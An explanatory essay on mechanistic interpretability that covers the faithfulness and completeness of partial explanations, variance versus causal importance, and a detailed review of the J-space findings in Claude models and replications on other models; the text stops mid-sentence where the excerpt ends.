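# Partial mechanistic explanations of neural networks: how faithful they are and what they leave unexplained

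## What an explanation of a network covers and what it leaves over

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the calculations inside a network produce its outputs. Its explanations are nearly always partial. Researchers can say what some parts of the calculation do, for example that certain numbers track the language of the text or that a component copies a name, but they have no description of the rest, the remainder. How far anyone can trust the described part as an account of the network depends largely on what the remainder does.

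Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight in a network, can repeat any calculation exactly and can change any number in the middle of it. But they lack a shorter description that would let them understand and predict the result, and any shorter description has to leave something out.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

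A neural network is made of layers. A simple layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation, and each entry is the output of one neuron. The nonlinear function allows the effect of one quantity to depend on the value of another. Without it, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the network could only add up weighted inputs.

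Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. From there it keeps one running vector at each position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. With h for the residual stream, a layer computes

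h′ = h + attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Because each layer only adds, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that all the heads and MLPs wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this sum as central, since it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from single components. The split is less clean than it looks. Each contribution depends on the sum of the earlier ones, so a change to an early term changes the later terms too. (The residual stream, despite its name, is not the remainder: it holds everything, readable or not.)

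### Reading a direction and changing it

Single neurons make poor units of description because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one per neuron, and reading it means taking the weighted sum of the activation. For example, if the activation is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the reading is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The part of the activation that lies along the direction is 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32), and the remainder is (0.24, −0.32). Several directions span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors you can get by scaling and adding them.

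Researchers usually find a direction for a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, attribute the field's turn towards interventions partly to this weakness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, count a pattern of activations as a representation of a property only if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property, removing that information must hurt the network's performance, and inserting the pattern when the input lacks the property must make the network respond as if the input had it.

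The last two conditions require interventions. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component or direction from a running network by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. The choice of replacement can change the resulting score substantially. In patching, the researcher copies part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, then lets the rest of the network continue. The effect of either intervention is the difference in some output measure between the normal run and the altered one.

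In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced an example that became standard. GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. They then patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names and measured how far the difference fell. For a concept with no single right answer, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses the total probability on tokens that express the concept.

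The direction of the patch also affects which components a researcher finds. A researcher can start from a normal run and corrupt one component, or start from a corrupted run and restore one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two procedures miss components in different cases. The researcher misses both of a pair of components if either is enough for the behaviour and only one is corrupted, or if the behaviour needs both and only one is restored, because the patch then changes nothing.

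### Faithfulness and completeness

An explanation is behaviourally faithful when the outputs it predicts match the network's outputs. It is mechanistically faithful when the internal steps it describes match the steps the network takes, which researchers test by intervening on those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this "explanatory faithfulness" and require that, at each layer, the intermediate activations that follow from the explanation closely match the network's own. An explanation is complete when it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. All three properties come in degrees. Faithfulness also holds only relative to a distribution of data, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) includes this in its definitions.

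A substitute model can reproduce a network's outputs without following the same steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a write-up on the forum LessWrong, gives an example using a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable substitute for a transformer's MLPs that is trained to reproduce their outputs with few active units. The original network in the example has two layers and four true-or-false inputs, and it answers yes if exactly one of the first two inputs is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, yet none of its second-layer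 units ever switched on. Instead, four of its first-layer units each recognised one of the four input combinations with the answer yes and wrote that answer directly. The transcoder therefore lacks the link between layers that the original network needs to work.

An explanation can match a network's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the network computes them. Whether that matters depends on the explanation's purpose. One commenter on the write-up cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input. The reply was that two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the schoolbook method, and a description of the first would still be false of the second. The commenter's standard seems sufficient for forecasting behaviour, but finding out whether a model calculated an answer or looked it up requires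 an explanation that describes the model's method correctly.

An explanation of how GPT-2 small does the name task can describe real steps correctly and still mispredict the output. Wang and colleagues found three attention heads, the Name Movers, that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Patching these heads sharply lowered the right name's lead. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, so an explanation that covered only the three Name Movers would predict more confidence in the right name than the model has.

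When a network has redundant parts, an explanation of it can be faithful but incomplete. Chen and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, separate paths, either of which suffices for the task. An explanation that covers only one path can describe that path accurately and reproduce every output, yet give no reason to expect that the model would still work through the other path if the first were deleted. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy in GPT-2 small, where heads called Backup Name Movers copy the name to the output mainly when the regular Name Movers have been knocked out. Their completeness test is designed to catch such cases. It removes the same components from the proposed circuit (the subset of the network that is supposed to do the task) and from the whole network, then checks whether the two still behave alike.

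That test takes a lot of computation because in principle it covers every subset of the circuit. Chen and colleagues prefer to delete the whole circuit and check that performance on the task collapses. Their own analysis shows that an incomplete circuit can pass this simpler test. When a behaviour needs two components together, a circuit with only one of them passes because deleting that one destroys the behaviour, even though it could never produce the behaviour alone. An explanation can also be fully complete without being faithful at all. For example, a list of every component with a wrong account of what each does leaves nothing out but gives no correct predictions. This is why Wang and colleagues added a third criterion, minimality, under which a circuit should contain no irrelevant parts.

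A network can have more than one minimal explanation, so minimality does not determine which one is right. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a toy network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and five components. One component carries x2, two carry x1, and two carry x1 XOR x2. The network combines all five by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of the values are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x2. The component that carries x2 gives the right output on every input by itself, and so does one copy of x1 combined with one copy of x1 XOR x2. These two circuits have no component in common, and both are minimal because removing any component from either one makes its output wrong on some inputs.

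The scores are lower in real models. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

### Variance explained and causal effect

Researchers evaluate many methods by how well they reconstruct activations, without measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, divided by the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. It is zero when the reconstruction is perfect and one when the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean.

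The fraction of variance left unexplained weights each direction by how much it varies, but the rest of the network may weight directions differently. Suppose an activation has two independent entries, u with variance 99 and v with variance 1, and the output is 10v. A reconstruction that keeps only u leaves 1% of the variance unexplained but loses the output entirely, while one that keeps only v leaves 99% unexplained but gets every output right. For a linear output, a direction matters in proportion to its variance times the square of the weight the output puts on it.

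The same thing happens in trained networks without anyone arranging it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned two independent yes-or-no classifications of the same input, an easy one that was a simple linear function and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. It got both right on new data. In the layer just before the output, where each answer can be read off linearly, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A summary of that layer by its largest components would show the easy feature clearly and the hard one barely at all, though the network relies on the hard one for one of its two classifications. The easy feature's large share of the variance is irrelevant to that classification. The difference in variance arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and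 training on the hard feature first narrowed it.

Removing low-variance directions from a language model's activations can make its predictions much worse. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the highest-variance directions of GPT-2's residual stream in the middle blocks and measured perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of equally likely options for the next token. Perplexity rose from 47 in the intact model to 3,441 with 8 of the 768 dimensions, which hold about 95% of the variance, and was still 145 with 256 dimensions, which hold about 99.9%. Salfati summarizes this as importance equals variance times sensitivity. The formula does not fully explain the result, because Salfati also found sensitivity to be about equal in all directions, which would make importance follow variance. However, sensitivity was measured by changing activations by 1% of their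 length, which may not predict the effect of deleting hundreds of directions at once.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that explained variance and behavioural effect need to be measured separately. One of its examples is the J-space, a small, readable part of the activations in Claude models. In the tested task, the J-space had a larger effect on behaviour than its share of the variance would suggest.

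The unexplained fraction can be low even when researchers understand little of the network. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, to activations at the last position of sentences from the name task. The full dictionary reproduced 99.7% of the variance in those activations, while the 15 entries that the researchers could connect with names reproduced 30.7%. The unexplained remainder is therefore 0.3% if "explained" means reconstructed, and 69.3% if it means understood.

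### A worked example

In a network that computes f = 3a + 2b + 4ab, where a and b are each +1 or −1, the first two terms are linear. The last is a product, so the effect of a depends on b. Raising a from −1 to 1 adds 14 to the output when b = 1 and subtracts 2 when b = −1.

| a | b | f | 3a + 2b | 3a + 2b + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| −1 | 1 | −5 | −1 | 3 |
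| −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 | −1 |

Suppose first that a and b are independent and take each value half the time. Then a, b and ab each have mean 0 and variance 1, and no two of them are correlated, so the variances of the terms 3a, 2b and 4ab add up to 9 + 4 + 16 = 29. The linear part, 3a + 2b, contributes 9 + 4 = 13, or about 45% of the variance. No other linear formula does better, because ab is uncorrelated with both a and b. The low score correctly indicates that the omitted term, 4ab, accounts for more than half of the variance.

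Suppose that a equals b in all the available data. The product ab is then always 1, and f becomes 3a + 2b + 4 on every example. This gives 9 when both are 1 and −1 when both are −1. The linear formula is exact on this data, so the fraction of variance unexplained is zero. But at a = 1, b = −1, the formula predicts 5 and the network gives −3, because the formula still adds 4 while the network subtracts 4.

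The data do not even determine the linear formula. Because a always equals b in the data, 5a + 4 and 5b + 4 fit just as perfectly, though at a = 1, b = −1 they predict 9 and −1. To choose among the three formulas, a researcher has to make a and b differ, for instance by patching b from one example into a run on another. This puts the network in a state that the data never produced, which lets the test distinguish the formulas but also gives a reason to object to it, since the error at a = 1, b = −1 never appears if a and b are always equal in use.

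Probes can have the same problem. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses Samuel Marks's observation that a probe trained to detect a feature v1 only on examples where another feature, v2, is absent could learn v1 XOR v2 instead, because the two are identical on those examples. They give opposite answers when v2 is present. (XOR is the product ab in another notation, up to a sign.) In the paper's toy network, reading out the XOR took larger weights than reading out v1. Training that penalises large weights would therefore tend to find v1, so probes may fail this way less often than the ambiguity in the data alone would suggest.

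### Ways to treat a remainder

Researchers deal with the undescribed part of a network in five main ways. In the example, with 3a + 2b as the readable part and 4ab as the remainder, they look like this:

- **Leave it running.** The researcher changes only the readable part and lets the network compute everything else as usual, so 4ab still reaches the output.
- **Remove it.** The researcher sets the remainder to zero or to its average and checks how well 3a + 2b does alone.
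- **Replace it with values from other inputs.** The researcher takes the product from a different, randomly chosen example, so that it keeps its usual size but loses its connection with the present a and b.
- **Carry it as a labelled error.** The researcher adds a term e to the explanation and sets it to whatever is missing on each input, which makes the total exact and leaves e without a description.
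- **Bound its worst effect.** The researcher proves that the remainder can never move the output by more than a certain amount, which here is 4 in either direction.

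## The J-space, a small readable part of a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides one of the clearest examples of a readable part that is small but causally important. The researchers searched Claude models for directions that make the model more likely to say particular words. These directions account for little of the variance in activations, but changing them changes what the model reports and how it answers questions that take more than one step. Most of the experiments alter only these directions and leave the rest running, so they also give evidence about what the rest does.

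### From a Jacobian to a direction for each word

A small change to the residual stream at one layer and one position passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position. It also shifts the final vectors at later positions, because attention carries information forward. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian is the matrix that converts the change into the shift. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier vector.

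This matrix differs from text to text because the layers in between are nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the usual effect of a change rather than its effect in one passage, so they averaged the matrix over a thousand passages of 128 tokens. Within each passage they averaged over every starting position t and every position t′ from t onwards:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Each layer has its own J. In the earlier example, f = 3a + 2b + 4ab, a small change in a changes f by 7 times that amount when b = 1 and by −1 times that amount when b = −1. The average is 3, which keeps the part of a's effect that does not depend on b and discards the part that does.

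Let W be the model's last matrix, which has one row per token. The product WJ also has one row per token, but its rows, called the J-lens directions, apply to the earlier layer. The row for "spider" is the direction in which a small push at that layer raises the logit of "spider" the most, averaged over texts and over present and later positions.

To read an activation h, Gurnee and colleagues compute

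lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last matrix and softmax turns logits into probabilities. They then sort the tokens by score. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers' lists, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Two older methods produce similar lists. The logit lens leaves out J and applies the last matrix directly, as if the middle layers already used the last layer's coordinates. The tuned lens trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on six types of prompt with a known, unspoken intermediate step, and the J-lens ranked that step higher than the other two lenses did on every type. The J-lens was also the worst at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider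 this an advantage, because a lens that predicts the output well can skip the intermediate steps. For example, on a question whose steps run from Mars to red, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards.

The J-lens lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network. They name recognisable concepts from about 38% of the depth to about 92%, and in the last few layers they mainly give the next token. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers hold no such concepts or an averaged Jacobian cannot read them.

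### The J-space component and the remainder

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has entries, so a sum of word directions can reproduce any activation, and in many ways, if it can use any number of words. Take activations with only two entries and three word directions: cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and bird (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4.2) equals both 3 × cat + 4.2 × dog and 5 × bird + 0.2 × dog. Neither sum is very informative, since cat and dog can make any activation with two positive entries. If the sum can use only one word, most activations fit badly, so a good fit is informative. The best fit here is 5.16 × bird, or about (3.10, 4.13). Its error is only 0.12, compared with the activation's length of 5.16.

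Gurnee and colleagues impose a limit of this kind by defining the J-space as the set of activations that equal a sum of at most k word directions with nonnegative weights. They usually keep k at 25 or below. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the activation minus that point. Checking every set of 25 words would take far too long, so they use an approximate search called gradient pursuit. Because many word directions overlap, the search can select a word closely related to the one that fits best.

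The name is slightly misleading because, as the explainer *J-Space* (2026) points out, the J-space is not a vector space. The sum of two activations that each need 25 words may need 50 and fall outside the set.

The figure of 25 comes from a comparison with chance. Gurnee and colleagues kept adding word directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a direction from an equally large random set would. In the middle layers this typically happened after about 25. The number of separate ideas seems to be much smaller. After Claude reads the single word "shark", the list contains "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present anywhere in the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had suggested in *External commentary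 on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that redundant words may inflate the count.

With the typical number of words at each layer, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the random directions explained. *J-Space* warns that this does not mean the component makes up 10% of the model's dimensions or information. The figure is also a poor measure of how much the component matters, for the reasons given above about variance and causal effect, and measuring that requires an intervention.

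### Swapping each part separately

The main intervention is a swap between two word directions. The researcher works out how much of each the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. If an activation contains 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", the swap leaves it with 1 of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby". In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "soccer" with "rugby", it answered "Rugby".

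Swaps also change answers that depend on an unspoken step. On the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, which require the model to identify something and then recall a fact about it, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

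These results show that a swap in the J-space can change the answer, but they don't rule out that a swap in the remainder can too. The remainder might contain its own representation of "spider", and swapping that might work just as well. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues needed representations of concepts found without the J-lens.

For verbal report, they recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. For two-hop questions, they averaged activations over prompts with the same intermediate, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The prompts for each intermediate implied it through different clues and asked different things about it. They then split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part. The J-space component used up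 to 16 words for verbal report and up to 25 for two-hop questions.

| | Verbal report | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vector's variance in the J-space component | 6–7% (median) | about 10–15% |
| Success when swapping plain word directions | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success when swapping the remainder with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

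The two columns use different standards for success. A verbal-report swap counted as a success if the new concept was among the model's five most likely outputs, while a two-hop swap had to make the new answer the most likely one.

The verbal-report figures of 59% and 5% also depend on how the changes were scaled. Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length, so the figures compare the two parts at equal length. In the original vector, the J-space component has 6.5% of the variance and is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the rescaling made it almost four times stronger relative to the remainder.

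This probably doesn't explain most of the gap. In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it found. When they added the J-space component of a concept while the model read the question, the model reported that concept nearly as often as when they added the plain word direction. It rarely reported the concept when they added the remainder, even at several times the strength.

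### Holding the J-space coordinates fixed

Swapping the remainder changed 28% of the answers to two-hop questions, which needs more explanation than the 5% for verbal report. Later layers might read the new intermediate directly from the remainder and work out the answer from there. Or they might first copy the new intermediate into the J-space, after which the answer would depend on the J-space as usual.

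Gurnee and colleagues separated these possibilities by swapping the remainder while holding some J-space coordinates at their values from a normal run. They fixed the coordinates for the intermediate's own word and for every word in the J-space component of the intermediate's vector. If later layers could get the answer directly from the remainder, the swap should still have worked, but its success rate fell from 28% to 6%. So most of the remainder's effect on these answers passes through the J-space, and the test rules out a direct route strong enough to produce most of the 28% by itself.

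Fixing the J-space coordinates at their normal values doesn't rule out a backup route, because the original intermediate stays in the J-space. If the original was China and the swap puts France into the remainder, the later layers receive both, and a route from the remainder that matters only when the J-space is empty would go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues' imagined model with two sufficient paths has the same problem.

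Another experiment makes it less likely that the model has a strong backup route to the answer outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. When the range was wide enough, the model's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. A complete second route should have preserved at least some of that accuracy. A control that removed random directions makes it less likely that general damage caused the drop.

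The swap results are also uneven across subjects. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 192 trials, using sixteen questions, such as the capital or language of a country. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but, at normal strength, in none of 48 for numbers. Failures were most common where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match those for the number words. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

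### What the remainder does

Most of the model's routine text processing seems to need only the remainder. The best evidence comes from tasks that use the same piece of information in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming their language, and replaced the language's word direction with another language's at the positions of the question. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French. Asked for a famous author in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence there did not mean that the task depended on it.

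The swap in this experiment covered only the question, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on the unchanged activations of the passage. A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. The model read text with lines of a regular width and was asked either to continue the text, to give the number of characters in a line, or to give the first letter of that number.

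When the model continued the text, it broke the lines at about the right width, yet the J-lens lists contained essentially no numbers. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lists, and the swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the number's first letter, more numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from F to S, the first letter of "sixty". The pattern held across eleven passages. The remainder evidently contains some measure of line width good enough for breaking lines, and the model brings it into the J-space only when the task requires the number in another form.

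The remainder also reflects the actual text in cases where the J-space reflects an instruction. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, and the word "python" rose in the J-lens lists. They also trained a linear probe to distinguish real Python from other code and removed its J-space component, so that it read only the remainder. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, while real Python code changed it a great deal. Tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters gave the same result. In the tense test, a past-tense sentence changed the probe's output by six standard deviations while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

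Some calculation takes place in the remainder too. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in that order as the layers progress. Swapping 21 or 42 for another number changes the answer. Swapping 4 or 17 has almost no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside the J-space and then writes the result into it. The J-lens can therefore show the results of some steps without showing how the model got them. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, describes this as finding a model's variables rather than its algorithms. (Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation.)

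To see what the remainder can do with less help from the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions during fourteen tasks. They spared any word that was among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the model could still say its answer. Several tasks were almost unaffected even when the removal covered the widest range of layers:

- multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU
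- picking the odd one out
- finding answers in a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

On other tasks, performance fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These tasks included two-hop questions, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and open-ended trivia. On school-level maths problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, perhaps because the written steps replaced those it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

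This experiment removed only ten of the roughly 25 J-space directions typically active at each position, and only in some layers, although Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. The tasks the model could still perform therefore show its abilities with a badly damaged J-space, which are probably close to, but not quite the same as, its abilities without one.

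### Whether the definition guarantees the result

J-lens directions are, by construction, the ones with the largest average effect on words, so it may seem inevitable that they do best in a test of which words the model produces. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some connection with verbal report follows from the method, and Dehaene and Naccache call reportability "the very thing the J-space was built to capture". The objection that the result was inevitable seems mostly right for the verbal-report experiments. Splitting a concept's vector into a J-space component and a remainder comes close to sorting it by average effect on words, so the J-space component then has more effect on the word the model reports.

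The objection can be broadened to cover the other experiments. The later layers amplify J-lens directions more than most others, so a change along them could strongly affect almost any output. If so, a swap should disturb every task to a similar degree. But the swap from "Spanish" to "French" left the model's ability to continue a Spanish passage intact, even though that task also consists of producing words.

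The two-hop results depend less on the definition. The direction for "ant" is defined as the one that most promotes the word "ant", which doesn't require it to promote "6" on a question about legs. It could still do so if the directions for "ant" and "6" overlapped. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the intermediate ("ant") and the answer ("6") at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, whereas an overlap would make both take effect at the same depth. Nanda finds this persuasive, but reports that the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Overlap might explain part of the effect there.

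The arithmetic prompt provides a stricter test, though only on one example. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both replacements use the same direction for 63, so a fixed overlap between that direction and an answer can't explain the two different answers. The later layers must treat the number differently depending on which step it replaces. This is the strongest reason to think that the J-space holds quantities the model goes on to calculate with, and not only words it is about to output.

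### What counts as automatic

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that depend on the J-space "flexible" and tasks that do not "automatic". They also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not depend on the J-space. Under that definition, the statement that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would be true by definition and would give no information about the model.

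Gurnee and colleagues propose a version of the claim that could be proved false, which is that the model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever later operation the context calls for. This gives a reason to expect the line-width results in advance. Breaking lines at a regular width is a narrow skill that a model could learn as a fixed procedure, while giving the first letter of the word for a line's length is an unusual task that requires the number in a general form.

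The removal experiment fits less well with Anthropic's summary, which lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. Performance held up on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended trivia, though many trivia questions combine several clues and so may not be simple recall. The model can do the tasks that held up by choosing from a few options or copying from the text, while most of the tasks that got worse require it to generate an answer. Sparing the ten most likely next tokens does not protect words that the model will need a few tokens later, so removing J-lens directions might interfere with producing longer answers as well as with reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model still failed two-hop questions, which have short answers, and could still do most written-out maths, which has long ones.

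Another result is hard to predict from the distinction. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed the direction for "France" from the earlier part of the middle layers, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say the implied word when asked to avoid it. Naming a country from clues seems at least as flexible as avoiding it, yet naming it didn't depend on the J-space until later layers.

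Gurnee and colleagues say that they chose tasks where the distinction seemed clear, and that they cannot tell in advance whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. In a proper test, someone would sort new tasks into automatic and flexible before anyone ran the swaps. Until then, "automatic" is best read as a label for tasks that the swaps did not disrupt, though the line-width and language experiments are good evidence that the label reflects a real difference in how the model uses information.

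### Tests on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters. They averaged the Jacobian over 25 passages instead of a thousand. The smaller sample is probably not a serious weakness, because Gurnee and colleagues found that even ten passages gave a J-lens that beat the two older lenses. In the review, Nanda concludes that models do store some intermediate results in a shared form and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. Nanda is more cautious about the finer claims on how the J-space is structured, some of which might have other explanations or might not hold for other models. Anthropic describes the work as a replication of some of its own findings.

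There is less evidence from smaller models. *J-Space* applied the lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" reached the top of the list at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The test used a single prompt and included no swap to check whether the model used the concept. Elie's *J-space, open models*, a set of experiments that an AI model largely ran by itself, found that J-lens directions in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters fall into early, middle and late blocks of layers, much as they do in Claude. This similar geometry is consistent with a J-space that does the same job, but doesn't establish that there is one.

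A self-described beginner tried the J-lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) and concluded that it does not work on them. The test compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model would predict next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Using 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did far better. The improvement suggests that unusual activations at the start of a text had distorted the average.

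This result conflicts with the Claude findings less than it appears to. The J-lens also came last in Claude at predicting the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues do not want it to do well on that measure. The GPT-2 test's second measure is harder to dismiss. It checked how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places further on, which should suit the J-lens because its average includes later positions. The J-lens lost on that measure too, and in GPT-2 medium it fell further behind at greater distances. However, predicting words that appear later in a text is not the same as identifying unspoken intermediate steps.

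Size may matter simply because a model that can't answer a two-hop question may have no intermediate step for any lens to find. Nanda advises anyone repeating the work to choose questions that their model can answer without writing out its reasoning, and to check that the lens finds the intermediate steps. The GPT-2 test included no such questions and no swaps, so although it shows that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's text poorly, it doesn't show whether GPT-2 has anything like a J-space.

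## Higher-order effects that a linear readout misses

The J-lens replaces all the later layers with one matrix, which can only scale numbers and add them. The layers also multiply quantities together, compare them with thresholds and determine which earlier positions to copy from. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters, partly because some want to know what an activation contains and others want to know what the network does with it.

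### The expansion around an activation

Let F be the part of the network that runs from some layer to the logit of one token, h the activation at that layer, and δ a change to it. If F is smooth near h, then

F(h + δ) = F(h) + Σ Jᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + rest.

Jᵢ is the rate at which the logit changes with entry i of the activation, so the first sum is the part a Jacobian captures. Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which Jᵢ changes with entry j. The second sum therefore contains the joint effects of pairs of entries and the effect of each entry's square. The last term is whatever is not included in these two sums.

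Halving δ halves the first sum but quarters the second, so the first-order term dominates when the change is small enough. But replacing one concept with another is not a small change, and when a network has thresholds, the last term can account for the entire change in output. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is −1 outputs 0, and all its derivatives there are zero. The expansion therefore predicts that the output will stay at 0, however many terms you add, but raising the input by 3 makes the output 2.

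The second-order term also determines whether averaging the Jacobian loses information. If every Hᵢⱼ were zero everywhere, the Jacobian would be the same on every text, and averaging it over a thousand passages would lose nothing. Where H is not zero, the Jacobian from one text is wrong for another, and the average may be wrong for all of them.

### A gate with an average weight of zero

Suppose the output is g × b. The gate g is 1 in a tenth of contexts and 0 in the rest, and b is a quantity that averages zero. For example, b could be the evidence for one answer over another, and g could be whether the text asks the question at all. Changing both gives

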